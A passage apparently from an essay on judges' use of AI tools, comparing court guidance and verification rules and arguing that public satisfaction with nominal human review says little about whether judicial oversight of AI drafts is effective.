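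The guidance goes beyond warning by distinguishing between tasks. It advises against using AI for legal analysis or for research that the judge cannot verify independently, and lists summarising text as a potentially useful task. The advice on research is sensible, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that judges respond to such advice when it comes with practice. The course in that trial also recommended AI summaries, and the recommendation is equally doubtful here.

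Wingate's rule in Mississippi about attaching printed cases is much narrower, but it changes the task itself, and anyone can spot a missing printout without knowing psychology. A court could combine the two approaches by giving general guidance on which tasks to avoid and requiring a specific check for each task it allows.

### Why public approval may not reveal routine acceptance

Public disapproval may not expose judges who approve whatever the software produces. In experiments by Chen and colleagues (2026) with 7,651 participants, people perceived decisions by machines as unfair, but human review removed that perception even when the reviewer's scrutiny was minimal.

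The finding concerns perceived fairness, not accuracy. People may have good reasons to value a human decision-maker, who can show mercy, listen to an objection and take responsibility. But if a brief review satisfies them, their approval is weak evidence that the reviewer was careful. Suppose one court's judges read the file before they open the AI's draft, while another's sign the draft after a glance. People surveyed could rate both courts equally fair, even if the second let through many more errors.

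The public would have even less information outside an experiment. A litigant sees the judge's name on the ruling but not how long the judge spent on it or which documents the judge opened. Someone who loses because of an invented quotation may complain if they notice it, but most people who hear about the case will know only that a judge decided it.

This weakens one of the pressures that might lead courts to do more than issue a notice. A court could gain public acceptance by adding a nominal human review, which requires almost no effort, whereas a thorough review takes judges' time and may not make the court look any fairer. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to assess whether oversight under Article 14 is effective.
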